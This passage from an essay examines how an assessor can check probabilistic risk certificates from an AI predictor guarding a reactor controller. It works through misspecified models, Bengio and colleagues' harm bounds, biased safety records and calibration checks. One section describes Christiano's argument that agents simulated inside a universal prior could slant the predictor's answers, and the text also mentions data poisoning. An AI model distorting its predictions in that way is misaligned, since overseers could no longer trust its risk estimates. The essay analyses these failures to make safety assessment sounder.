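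This happens because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations, a and b, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave each observation. The logarithms of these ratios add, and the average step in favour of a is D(P* ‖ P_b) − D(P* ‖ P_a). If a is nearer to the truth, b's posterior probability therefore shrinks exponentially. Only the difference between the two distances matters, so the posterior becomes just as certain of a when both explanations are badly wrong. In the reactor example, the clear-jacket explanation is 2.9 nats from the truth per 100,000 batches and the fouled-jacket explanation is 3.4. Because of this half-nat difference, each further 100,000 batches multiplied the odds for the clear jacket by about 1.7.

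Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a fixed set of parameter values. The set can have more than one member, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that for much larger classes of models the posterior concentrates near the explanations with the smallest divergence, and worked out how fast. These results need extra conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed by example that placing prior weight close to the best explanation, the usual condition, is not enough.

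Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012, in Jewson's summary, that the posterior becomes bell-shaped around the nearest explanation and narrows as data accumulate, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one dataset to another. A 95% interval therefore may not contain even the nearest explanation 95% of the time. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) extends this type of result to some models without the usual smoothness assumptions.

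### A normal model of a heavy-tailed pressure

Another of the firm's vessels is older and was not part of the controller's trial. The supplier has the peak pressure of each past batch, and the vessel's limit lies 5 standard deviations above the mean. The true peaks follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance, which is a bell curve with much heavier tails than the normal. The supplier's hypothesis class contains only normal distributions, with any mean and standard deviation.

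The nearest normal distribution has the same mean and variance as the true distribution. It gives a 2.9 in 10 million chance of exceeding the limit per batch, about one thirty-fifth of the assessor's cap of 1 in 100,000. The true chance is 6.6 in 10,000, which is 66 times the cap and about 2,300 times the normal distribution's figure.

After 1,000 typical batches, the model's 95% interval for this chance is roughly 0.8 to 9 in 10 million, and after a million batches it is about 2.8 to 3.0 in 10 million. The records would by then contain about 660 overpressures, but the posterior estimate would still be 2.9 in 10 million, because every normal distribution with the right mean and variance gives that value. The interval is also too narrow to reflect how much the estimate varies between datasets. With tails this heavy, the sample standard deviation varies twice as much as the normal model implies.

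Anyone who looked at a million records would notice 660 overpressures. But an assessor is much more likely to be given 1,000 records, and there is about an even chance that none of those contains a peak above the limit.

### A posterior that doesn't settle

A misspecified learner may not even end up with the best explanation it has. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) built a simple case of this failure in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (journal version 2017).

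A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the output is pure noise around zero. On tails, input and output are both exactly zero. The learner chooses among polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and its only false assumption is that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The best available model is a flat line at zero, which is also the simplest and starts with substantial prior weight.

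With 100 points, about half of them at zero, the posterior's average curve follows the noise. As the sample grows, the posterior shifts to increasingly complex models, and its predictions stay poor. The main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of polynomial terms, gave essentially the same result. Ordinary Bayesian inference did very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained the learner only on the noisy points, for which its assumption is correct, so the failure came from including the points that lie exactly on the right line.

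Their explanation is that the posterior spreads over many complex models, and the average of those models' predictions is not in the class. This average can have a better logarithmic score than the best single model but a worse squared error. They write that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score. An assessor cares about particular pressures, so she can't infer from an excellent training loss that the supplier's answers about them are good.

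Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether this happens with real data. It could happen with ordinary data, though. A plant log in which half the entries are idle runs, recorded at exactly the set pressure, has much the same structure.

### Harm bounds that need the truth in the class

A supplier could also guard against its favoured explanation being wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. Averaging their predictions can miss a danger if the correct theory is in the minority, but the highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct theory's. Their bounds therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible instead of the posterior average.

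The first bound covers independent observations from a fixed source and a countable list of distinct theories. If the true theory has positive prior weight, its posterior tends to one. The proof first establishes this for a truth drawn at random from the prior. Because the list is countable, no single theory with positive weight can be an exception. The bound uses the theory that maximises posterior probability times predicted harm. This product is at least as large as the true theory's, so once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory must predict at least as much harm. Its harm estimate is therefore an upper bound on the true one from some point on, but the result doesn't specify when.

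The second family of bounds allows the data to depend on what came before, as happens when a controller's earlier actions affect later batches. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Each observation multiplies W by the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities that the theories in the class assigned to it, divided by the probability that the true theory assigned to it. Averaged over what the true theory generates, this factor is at most one, so W never rises in expectation. A positive quantity that never rises in expectation has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ.

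The plausibility test ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a list of those that each hold at least a share α of the combined posterior weight of themselves and all theories ranked above them. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound on harm is the highest estimate from any theory on the list.

In the original reactor example, suppose the supplier does include the blocked coolant line, with its true rate of 3 overpressures in 100,000 and a prior of 1% taken from the clear jacket. With δ at 5%, α has to be just under 0.0005. After the 20,000 trial batches, the posterior is 97.7% for the clear jacket, 1.6% for the fouled one and 0.7% for the blocked line. The controller would pass if judged by the average rate, which is 0.67 in 100,000. But all three explanations are still on the list, so the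 bound is the fouled jacket's 10 in 100,000 and the controller fails, as it should. If the clean record reached 57,000 batches, the fouled jacket would drop out and the bound would fall to the true rate of 3 in 100,000.

If the class leaves out the blocked line, the true theory has a prior of zero, so no positive α qualifies and the theorem gives no guarantee. An assessor who kept α at 0.0005 anyway would see the bound fall to 0.5, a sixth of the true rate, after the same 57,000 clean batches. At the true rate, a run that clean has an 18% chance of occurring, and the supplier's output would give her no warning. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that the bounds require the true theory to have positive prior weight. They note that when it has none, the independent-data result holds instead for the theories nearest to the truth. For the older vessel, a cautious bound over a fine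 grid of normal distributions would also approach 2.9 in 10 million.

An experiment tested the bounds on a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits. The machine explodes if a single reward passes a threshold, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely and has up to 25 pulls. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a cut-off.

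Over 10,000 episodes, the performance of the guardrail based on the second bound depended heavily on α. With α near 1 it seldom rejected an arm and explosions were frequent, while with α near 0 it rejected almost everything, which kept both explosions and rewards low. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail using the plain posterior average. With large α it usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%. Even a guardrail given the true string allowed many explosions at a cut-off of 10%, because 25 pulls, each with a 10% risk, end in an explosion 93% of the time.

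A 95% guarantee in this game needs α below about 1 in 20,000, where the guardrail hardly lets the agent act. The true string always began with a prior of about 1 in 1,000, so the experiment measures how much caution restricts the agent under favourable conditions. It doesn't show what happens when the truth is missing from the hypotheses.

### A class of all programs

LawZero responds by making the class so large that the truth can't be outside it. In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one model in the class is exactly correct. They justify this by the generality of the language used to write the models, which includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. The Church–Turing thesis holds that programs can carry out any effective calculation, so such a language should be able to express every known scientific model. Every model gets a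 positive prior probability, and shorter models get exponentially higher ones.

This formally meets the condition of the 2024 bounds, but a positive weight can be too small to matter. If the prior halves with each extra bit of length, a true theory 1,000 bits longer than a rival starts with odds of 2^1000 to 1 against it. Overcoming those odds takes 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats of evidence. If the true theory predicts each observation better by 0.001 nats on average, that means 693,000 observations, or 69 years of the firm's production. If the supplier learns only whether each batch overpressured, a theory with the true rate of 3 in 100,000 outpredicts a rival with a rate of 0.5 in 100,000 by just 0.00003 nats per batch. It would then take 24 million batches, or 2,400 years. The cautious bound doesn't help either, because α would have to be below 10^-302. A list that inclusive would contain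 almost any theory the data had not flatly contradicted, and relying on the most pessimistic of those would mean forbidding everything.

These figures are unfair to LawZero in two respects. A theory's length depends on the language, and "coolant lines sometimes block" is a short sentence. The supplier would also read maintenance records and accident reports, and one good report of a blocked line at a similar plant could provide more evidence than a century of batch outcomes. Some errors also show up in ordinary data. The older vessel's true distribution predicts outcomes better than the nearest normal distribution by 0.047 nats per batch, so it would overcome even a 1,000-bit handicap after about 15,000 batches. The reply is fairly convincing for hazards that people have described or that affect everyday measurements, but weak for a hazard that nobody has written down and that shows only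 in rare accidents.

A real supplier also can't weigh every program. No computer can calculate the universal prior, the standard way of weighting all programs by length, and its weights depend on the choice of programming language. If neither the Predictor nor the component that proposes explanations to it ever comes up with the blocked line, that explanation has a working weight of zero, whatever weight the formal prior gives it. The error is then part of the computation gap, but the certificate is just as wrong until more computing power closes that gap.

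The assessor can check whether the class contains a hypothesis that predicts this particular harm roughly correctly, because a certificate does not need one that is exactly true. For the older vessel, a class of t distributions with the wrong degrees of freedom would do, provided its tails were about heavy enough.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

A class of all programs also includes programs that simulate agents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that such programs might hold much of the weight in the universal prior. A short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants could infer that someone elsewhere makes decisions using the universal prior, and make the program's output match that person's data. Once the program gained enough weight, they could change its answer to the one question that mattered to them.

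If this happened, a motive would shape the supplier's answers even though the supplier has no goals. Training would pull Q towards P_n as intended, but P_n would contain an answer that an agent inside a hypothesis had chosen for its effects. That is a deliberate distortion by the definition used for the reactor. It is part of the gap between P_n and P*, which the supplier's own wishes could not affect, and more computing power would make Q reproduce it more faithfully. LawZero's safety theorem covers Predictors that give such a hypothesis more weight than the posterior does, but not the weight it has in the posterior itself.

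Past data can't rule out a program that matches the true theory on every question before the decisive one. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories in the 2024 paper, one about when harm occurs and one about when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the data don't change their prior odds.

How much the agents could do depends on those odds. Suppose there are only two theories: the true one, which gives the reactor 3 overpressures in 100,000, and the agents' program, which gives none. To pull the average below 1 in 100,000, the agents' program needs more than two thirds of the weight, so it has to be at least one bit shorter than the true theory. Blocking a controller is far easier. A program that predicts certain disaster needs a weight of only 1 in 100,000 to reach that limit by itself, so it can be 16 bits longer than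 the true theory. Taking the most pessimistic plausible theory, as the 2024 bounds do, protects against false reassurance but makes blocking even easier.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If one of these models came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by asking the Predictor for its explanations. It would also make the guardrail more cautious, because it would predict the harm the agent would do.

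This answer works well for agents in the modelled world. If a contractor falsifies cleaning reports, a supplier that models him as a liar will predict more fouling. It works less well for Christiano's agents, who compute the answer rather than act in the modelled plant. Their program gives a low probability of overpressure, and asking for explanations would expose them only if the supplier could put into words where that figure came from.

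A stronger reply is that computing power is limited. A hypothesis that a real supplier can run has to be much smaller than the supplier, so the agents in it would have to predict the supplier's behaviour with far fewer resources than the supplier has. A designer can strengthen this reply by making the prior penalise running time as well as length. But a true theory may also be slow to run, in which case it would be penalised too.

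However, the assessor can't tell from the builder's stated prior how much weight such hypotheses get. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses its own prior, which is the wrong one and makes networks generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse. This worry is still theoretical, and no supplier today does anything like a search through all programs, so an assessor with limited time should spend most of it on blocked coolant lines. But a builder who widens the class of hypotheses to be sure of including the truth also lets in more hypotheses of this kind.

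### What the assessor can check and repair

The easiest test is a predictive check, which generates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real records on a feature that matters. For the older vessel, the natural feature is the number of peaks more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. The normal model predicts an average of 0.03 such peaks in 1,000 batches, while the true average is 1.8. The chance of seeing at least one is 83%, but it would be 3% if the model were right, so one such peak is good reason to reject the model. The check covers only what the records cover, and a blockage that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 batches is absent from 97% of samples of this size.

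To find missing mechanisms, the assessor can use the firm's own hazard study. For each cause of overpressure that the engineers have listed, she asks the supplier how likely that cause is and how likely overpressure would be if it occurred. A near-zero answer for blocked coolant lines would show that the mechanism is missing from the model. This check takes some days of expert time and finds only hazards that somebody has thought of.

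She can also ask for the risk under a slightly different model, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution changes the older vessel's figure 2,300-fold, so the original figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. Jewson notes that people usually pick the alternatives ad hoc and that formal versions of the analysis are rare.

If a check fails, several repairs are possible. They give very different results for the older vessel, whose true chance of exceeding the limit is 6.6 in 10,000.

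| Method | Stated chance per batch | Result at a cap of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal class, ordinary posterior | 2.9 in 10 million | Wrongly approved |
| Normal curve fitted to the middle half of the peaks | 1 in a billion | Wrongly approved |
| Normal class, tempered posterior, top of the 95% interval after 1,000 batches | About 3 in a million | Wrongly approved |
| t distributions with 4 to 10 degrees of freedom | 1 to 11 in 10,000 | Refused |
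| Any symmetric, single-peaked distribution with this mean and variance | At most 9 in 1,000 | Refused |
| Any distribution with this mean and variance | At most 4 in 100 | Refused |

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power below one, the learning rate, so that data move the posterior more slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen propose a method called SafeBayes that learns this rate from the data. In their polynomial example, SafeBayes learned a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. A learned rate far below one also warns that the posterior has failed to settle. For the older vessel, a rate of one quarter gives the standard deviation an interval of the right width, but it doubles the width of the interval for the mean, which was already right. Jewson points out that a single rate can't in general correct every parameter. Tempering also doesn't change which explanation is nearest, so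 with more data the answer returns to 2.9 in 10 million.

Many of the other repairs that Jewson reviews replace the logarithmic score with a loss that gives outliers less influence. That is sensible for estimating a typical value, but here the outliers are the hazard. In an extreme version of this approach, fitting the normal curve to only the middle half of the peaks makes the stated risk nearly 300 times smaller than it is under the ordinary posterior.

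Widening the class works best in this example. The t distributions give risk estimates that differ by a factor of about ten, but all of them are over the cap, so the assessor can refuse the controller without deciding which is right. With a wider class, the assessor needs more data and computing before approving anything, and the members of the class are harder to inspect. Jewson warns that even very complex models can be misspecified.

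The assessor can go further by using a set of priors or distributions and reporting the worst case across the set. If she trusts only the mean and variance, her bound on the risk for the older vessel is 1 in 26. She could certify 1 in 100,000 on that basis only if the limit were 316 standard deviations above the mean. If she also assumes a symmetric curve with a single peak, the bound falls to about 9 in 1,000, which is still 13 times the true risk.

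Infra-Bayesian methods build sets of probability distributions into the hypotheses themselves, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview with one of the researchers behind the approach, gives an example with a string of bits. An ordinary learner treats every odd-numbered bit as a fair coin toss, but only a third of them are ones. Its prior effectively rules out the real sequence, but a set of distributions for the odd bits can still include it.

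A hypothesis about the reactor could similarly fix the law of heat transfer and leave the coolant supply unspecified. It would then cover a blocked line even if nobody had listed that fault. But with no limit on the supply, the worst case is no coolant at all, and the assessor would probably have to refuse every controller. To approve a controller, she needs a lower limit on the flow, and somebody has to measure how often the real flow falls below it.

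## Checking what the training data leave out or slant

To find out how often the coolant flow drops too low, someone has to measure it and keep records. The supplier learns from those records, which can mislead it even if it has no goals and the correct explanation is among those it considers. Operators may log some events and skip others, or a reading may be missing because it was high. Ten documents may repeat one person's mistake. The records may also predate changes to the plant.

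### When the supplier can ignore a gap

If a computer fault deletes a random tenth of the batch sheets, the rest still give the right failure rate, with slightly more uncertainty. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out how far this extends. Let θ be what the supplier wants to learn, such as the rate at which cooling fails, and let φ describe the habits of whoever keeps the records. The probability of ending up with a particular record is

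p(seen, pattern | θ, φ) = Σ p(seen, unseen | θ) × p(pattern | seen, unseen, φ).

Here "pattern" means which values are in the record and which are missing, and the sum runs over all possible unseen values. The data are missing at random if the last factor is the same whatever the unseen values were. That factor can then come out of the sum, leaving p(seen | θ) multiplied by a term that doesn't contain θ. If θ and φ are also "distinct", which for a Bayesian means independent in the prior, the extra term cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior, and the supplier can ignore how the gaps arose.

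According to Rubin, these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the gaps always leads to correct inferences. If one fails, ignoring the gaps may still give the right answer in a particular case, but it isn't guaranteed to. An assessor who computes an ordinary confidence interval instead of a posterior also needs the data to have been "observed at random".

Despite the name, data that are missing at random can have very regular gaps. Suppose a pressure recorder often cuts out on the night shift, and every batch sheet gives the shift. The gaps then depend on something in the record, so they won't bias a model that takes the shift into account. A guardrail creates gaps too, because nobody sees what a blocked valve setting would have done. If the guardrail decides only from recorded quantities, those outcomes are missing at random, and the supplier stays uncertain about them.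 If an operator also vetoes settings on a hunch that she doesn't write down, the outcomes may not be missing at random.

The second condition fails if badly run plants have more cooling failures and also keep worse logs. The number of gaps in the logs is then evidence about the failure rate, and a supplier that ignores the gaps discards that evidence.

### A log that loses four failures in five

Another line of the firm's vessels has relief valves, so a batch overpressures only if the cooling fails and the valve then fails to open. The valve fails once in 400 demands. The cooling fails in 100 of 10,000 batches. Operators log 20 of these failures, and the other 80 batches are missing from the record entirely, perhaps because spoiled batches are written on a paper form that nobody types in.

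The supplier therefore has 9,920 batches with 20 failures. From a flat prior, it infers a failure rate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.13% to 0.31%. The true rate is 1%. The assessor's limit is 1 overpressure in 100,000 batches, or 10 in a million.

| | Cooling failures per batch | Overpressures per million batches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's estimate | 0.2% | 5 | Passes |
| Top of the 95% interval | 0.31% | 8 | Passes |
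| Truth | 1% | 25 | Fails |

Taking the top of the interval doesn't help, because the interval only allows for chance variation among the batches in the log. With ten times as many batches and the same logging habits, it would narrow to about 0.18% to 0.23%. Even with unlimited data of this kind, the supplier would estimate the risk at 5 in a million, which is 20 in a million too low. That error is twice the assessor's limit.

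Rubin's first condition fails in this case because a batch has an 80% chance of vanishing if its cooling failed and no chance of vanishing otherwise. The supplier could drop the assumption that the log is complete and give each failure an unknown chance r of getting into it. The share of failures among logged batches is then

θr / (θr + 1 − θ).

The log fits a failure rate of 0.2% with complete logging, 1% with r at 20%, or 2% with r at about 10%. More logs of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, so their relative weights will always depend on the prior. If the supplier gave more than a quarter of its weight to the second explanation and the rest to the first, its average prediction would exceed the limit. Dividing the weight this way is better than false confidence, but approval would then depend on a guess about how diligent the operators are.

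If the firm numbers its batches, the assessor can see that 80 are missing from the log. If she counts every missing batch as a failure, she gets a failure rate of 1%, which happens to be exactly right, and she can refuse the controller without finding out where the sheets went. If the operators had instead logged those 80 batches as normal, the recorded failure rate would still be 0.2%, but she would see no gaps in the log.

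Recording that depends on the outcome does little harm when somebody knows the rule. Suppose 1% of batches fail and, to save space, a data system stores every failed batch but only one normal batch in ten. The failure rate in its files would be about 9%, but a supplier that knew the rule could recover the true rate by counting each stored normal batch ten times. Similarly, a gauge whose scale stops at 9 bar loses the highest readings, but a supplier with its data sheet can treat each missing value as "above 9 bar".

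### Recording who made a claim

LawZero's remedy for unreliable sources is contextualization, the step that records who claimed what. Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source made a statement, along with the venue and time. One of their examples records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The Predictor should assess the claim itself separately and give it a negligible probability, because it conflicts with most of the other data.

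In the reactor, the same method can correct for a contractor's mistaken report that a cooling jacket is clean. Suppose he is four times as likely to report this when the jacket is clean as when it is fouled. Starting from even odds, his report raises the probability of a clean jacket to 80%. Temperature readings then show poor heat transfer, which is 20 times as likely with a fouled jacket as with a clean one, and the probability falls to about 17%. If the data had contained "the jacket is clean" as an established fact, no reading could have changed the supplier's answer.

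Repeated copies are harder to handle. Suppose nine more documents repeat the contractor's report. A supplier that treats all ten as independent multiplies the odds of a clean jacket by four for each one and reaches about a million to one. The temperature readings reduce this only to about 52,000 to one. If the supplier knows that the other nine are copies, it counts the report once, and the readings outweigh it, as before.

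The source, venue and time of each document may not reveal the copying, because a maintenance manual can repeat the contractor's claim without mentioning him. Identical wording or a shared typing error would help reveal it. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations that include facts about the world to be favored in the end, partly because one fact can account for many reports at once. One mistaken contractor can too, so the supplier needs evidence that didn't come through him to choose between the two explanations.

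Contextualization gives less protection against a bad instrument, because direct measurements enter the training data as facts. If a gauge has stuck at 4 bar, "the gauge read 4 bar at noon" is still true, but "the pressure was 4 bar at noon" may be false. One of LawZero's examples of a factual statement is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, which is a claim about the weather, not about thermometer readings. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may introduce rare errors, and they recommend data-quality checks and more abstention in safety-critical uses.

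The builder also has some discretion over what counts as a fact. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, while the paper says that theories communicated by scientists are entered as communication acts, though the designers may make some exceptions. The choice matters little for smoking, but how the builder classifies a statement such as "valves of this type fail once in 400 demands" could decide whether a controller passes. The assessor should ask which such statements the builder has entered as facts.

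For the 80 missing batches, there is no claim to attribute to anyone. In the paper's framework, a dataset is a sequence of statements that someone has observed to be true, along with variables that record which statement came up at each step. A supplier could in principle learn from this selection as well as from the statements. But the paper treats the selection variables as causally exogenous, so the equations of a causal model do not represent a cooling failure as the cause of a missing sheet. A builder could work around this by adding statements about the log itself, such as "there is no sheet for batch 5,012", which the equations can link to a failure, but someone would first have to notice that the sheet is missing.

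### What the accuracy and safety arguments require of the data

Bengio and colleagues require the data to be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it must come to reveal as much about the true causal model as all the observable variables together would. The firm's log would not meet this requirement if it were the only evidence. The 80 unlogged failures were observable, and including them would have distinguished a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.2%, which no amount of further logging can do.

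The requirement has two weaknesses for the assessor. First, it applies in the limit of unlimited data, so she can't use it to judge whether this year's dataset is good enough. Second, the paper counts a statement as directly observable only if it has some chance of getting into the data. If a type of event has no chance of being logged and can't be deduced from other records, it need not be among the observable variables, and a dataset could meet the requirement without containing any trace of it.

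Another requirement is that every future variable has a past one with the same causal mechanism, so that what the supplier learned from old batches applies to new ones. The paper presents this as the assumption that causal laws are the same at all times. That is reasonable for the chemistry of resin, but even if the laws stay the same, a certificate can fail because conditions change. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which people use the model.

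Suppose the log is complete this time, and cooling fails in 0.2% of batches on ordinary days and 1% on days above 30°C. In the past, one batch in ten ran on a hot day, so the overall failure rate was 0.28%. That gives 7 overpressures in a million batches, which is low enough to pass. If four batches in ten run on hot days in future, the failure rate rises to 0.52% and the risk to 13 overpressures in a million batches.

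A world model that takes temperature as an input remains correct. The assessor can use it to add a condition to the certificate, that no more than a quarter of batches run on hot days, since the controller meets the limit as long as this holds. If nobody recorded the temperature, the supplier has only the overall figure of 0.28%, and the mechanism seems to the supplier to have changed. The requirement therefore depends on whether the records contain the conditions that matter, which Bengio and colleagues cannot settle in general.

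The new controller can itself cause a shift. For example, human operators may have avoided a fast feed rate that the controller often uses, leaving few such batches in the records. The assessor should then ask how many past batches resemble those the controller will run, rather than rely on the total.

Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the data to bring about a particular effect when the Predictor is used. They believe that such selection would be difficult, especially with contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. This is plausible if the aim is to steer a general-purpose Predictor towards an elaborate outcome, but much less plausible for a certificate that depends on one firm's log, because leaving out 80 sheets is enough to get a dangerous controller approved.

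### People with a reason not to report

Consequence invariance restricts how the builder trains the supplier, but it doesn't restrict the people who write the records. If the firm's managers hold back the 80 sheets because they want the controller approved, a supplier without goals passes on their distortion, and a complete audit of its training code would find nothing wrong. Outsiders can also plant false records in the training data (data poisoning). Contextualization should make this harder but doesn't rule it out.

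American nursing homes provide a well-documented case of slanted safety records. When a resident goes into hospital, the home must report any fall with a major injury in a standard assessment. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, uses these assessments to publish each home's fall rate on its Care Compare website. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025), by the US health department's inspector general, compared the assessments with hospital claims for the year to June 2023. The claims recorded 42,236 falls that put Medicare-enrolled residents in hospital with major injuries, and the homes did not report 18,369 of them.

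One home in New York reported 3 of its 13 falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had the highest overall rating, five stars. The published rates are simple percentages, not the output of a learned model. But families use them to predict which home will be safe, and a model trained on the same assessments would learn from data that omit the same falls.

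Homes with the lowest published fall rates failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the claims, while those with the highest rates failed to report about one-third. HHS OIG concludes that low published rates are likely due to missing reports rather than few falls. Part of this pattern is automatic, because leaving out a fall lowers a home's published rate. Even so, a family that picks the home with the lowest rate tends to pick one that reports badly.

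HHS OIG notes that homes may have a disincentive to report falls, but it did not determine why they failed to do so. For-profit homes left out 45% of falls, non-profit homes 39% and government homes 33%, which fits a financial motive. But homes left out 54% of falls among short-stay residents and only 27% among long-stay residents, even though the long-stay fall rate is the one that counts towards the star rating. If homes were mainly hiding falls to protect their ratings, one would expect them to leave out more of the long-stay falls. Staff may know short-stay residents less well, or may never hear what the hospital found.

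An earlier report, HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*, found an even larger gap among agencies that care for people at home. Neither report shows how much of the under-reporting was deliberate. The motive doesn't change the size of the error, since 80 missing sheets have the same effect whether a manager hid them or a clerk lost them, but it does affect what the firm does next. A firm that lost the sheets will probably keep better records once someone points out the problem, while one that hid them may learn which checks the assessor uses and hide the next ones more carefully.

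### Auditing the records

The assessor can start by tracing each important number back to the people or instruments that first recorded it. She doesn't need to do this for the whole training set. In the relief-valve example, the risk depends mainly on two numbers, the cooling failure rate and the valve's failure rate. For each, she should find out who made the original records, what they stood to lose by reporting a failure, and how many independent sources remain after she removes the copies. If the valve's figure of 1 in 400 comes from the manufacturer's tests of new valves in clean water, it may be far too low for valves that have spent years in contact with resin.

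She should then ask the supplier to model the recording process and to state the risk for different values of r, the chance that a failure is logged. The estimated risk stays under 10 in a million only if operators log more than about half of all failures. If she uses the top of the supplier's interval to allow for chance, they must log nearly 80%. These thresholds are more useful to her than the original estimate because she can ask whether operators are likely to log that many failures. The nursing homes reported 57% of serious falls, but that figure comes from another industry, so she still needs evidence about the firm.

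A single value of r may also be too simple. South Dakota's nursing homes left out 21% of falls, and those in Washington, DC, left out 64%. Correcting every home's count by the national average would have made the total about right, but the counts for Washington's homes would still have been too low. If the firm has several plants, the assessor should let r differ between them, and between shifts if she can.

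To measure r, she needs to compare the log with records that someone else collected for another reason, as hospitals did when they billed Medicare for treating falls. The relief valve might have a counter that records every time it has to open. If the counter showed 100 and the log had 20 failures, r would be 20%. If the counter sometimes misses a demand, she can still estimate the total by matching the two records. Suppose the counter recorded 90 demands, including 18 of the 20 logged failures. It recorded 90% of the logged failures, so if it recorded the same share of the others, there were 100 in all. This estimate assumes that the two records miss failures independently, which would be false if a power cut stopped both the counter and the logging computer.

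When no second record exists, an inspector can collect one. She would choose 1,000 batches at random, without telling the operators which, and check the cooling on each. At the true failure rate of 1%, she would find six or more failures about 93% of the time. If the log were complete and the rate were 0.2%, the chance of finding that many would be less than 2%. The check covers about a tenth of the firm's yearly production. Measuring overpressures directly would take thirty years, but the world model breaks the harm into steps, and the first step, a cooling failure, is common enough to count.

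Even an independent sample can have gaps. HHS OIG warns that hospital claims may not fully record the cause of an injury and records for patients with private Medicare plans are often less complete, so its own count may have missed some falls. The Medicare agency is now developing a fall measure that adds claims to the homes' reports. It also agreed to improve the reports and to consider similar changes to other quality measures, but HHS OIG lists both recommendations as unimplemented.

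The assessor will have to repeat the comparison after she issues the certificate. Once the firm can lose its approval over a logged failure, operators have a new reason not to log one, and a value of r measured before certification may no longer hold.

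## Checking the stated uncertainty

Even if the firm has repaired its records and the supplier's hypothesis class now includes a blocked coolant line, the supplier can still be surer of its figure than the evidence allows. Its posterior, P_n, may be overconfident, for example because it has concentrated on the nearest wrong explanation. Or the posterior may be sound, and the error lies in the computation gap between it and the trained Predictor, Q. These two faults need different repairs, but the assessor sees only a single number in either case.

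### Separating a poor approximation from an overconfident posterior

Every posterior obeys the laws of probability, so if a supplier's answers are incoherent, the incoherence must come from the approximation. In the original reactor example, the supplier stated an overpressure rate of 0.4 in 100,000. The assessor can also ask for the probability that the jacket is fouled, and for the overpressure rate if it is fouled and if it is clear. If the supplier answers 1.6%, 10 in 100,000 and 0.5 in 100,000 respectively, the overall rate should be about 0.65 in 100,000, not 0.4, so at least one of the supplier's answers departs from the posterior. A supplier can pass this test and still be wrong, because wrong answers can be coherent with each other. To expose an overconfident posterior, the assessor has to compare it with what happens in the plant.

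In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design, the Predictor can already answer either in one pass through the network or by averaging over a small set of explanations proposed by another component, the Explainer. Averaging should reduce the approximation error, but a small sample can leave out the explanations that matter most. If the Explainer draws 50 explanations in proportion to their posterior weights, it misses the fouled-jacket explanation 44% of the time, and the average is then 0.5 instead of 0.66.

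Samples are more likely to miss rarer faults. A fault that occurs in 1 batch in 10,000 and leads to overpressure half the time adds 5 in 100,000 to the risk by itself, which is five times the limit, yet 99.5% of samples of 50 would omit it. A better Explainer would sample dangerous explanations more often than in proportion to their weights, then reduce their influence to compensate, provided it can recognise them.

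The assessor can also ask the supplier how likely it is that its own posterior probability of overpressure, P_n, is below 1 in 100,000. This claim is mathematically true or false once the prior and data are fixed, so any doubt about it reflects limited computing power, as Bengio and colleagues point out. An answer of 60% would be a clear warning, but an answer of 99.9% would be weaker evidence that the claim is true, because it comes from the same network whose accuracy is in doubt.

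### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues use the term epistemic caution for avoiding confident answers that the posterior does not support. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if

Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n < 1 − ρ.

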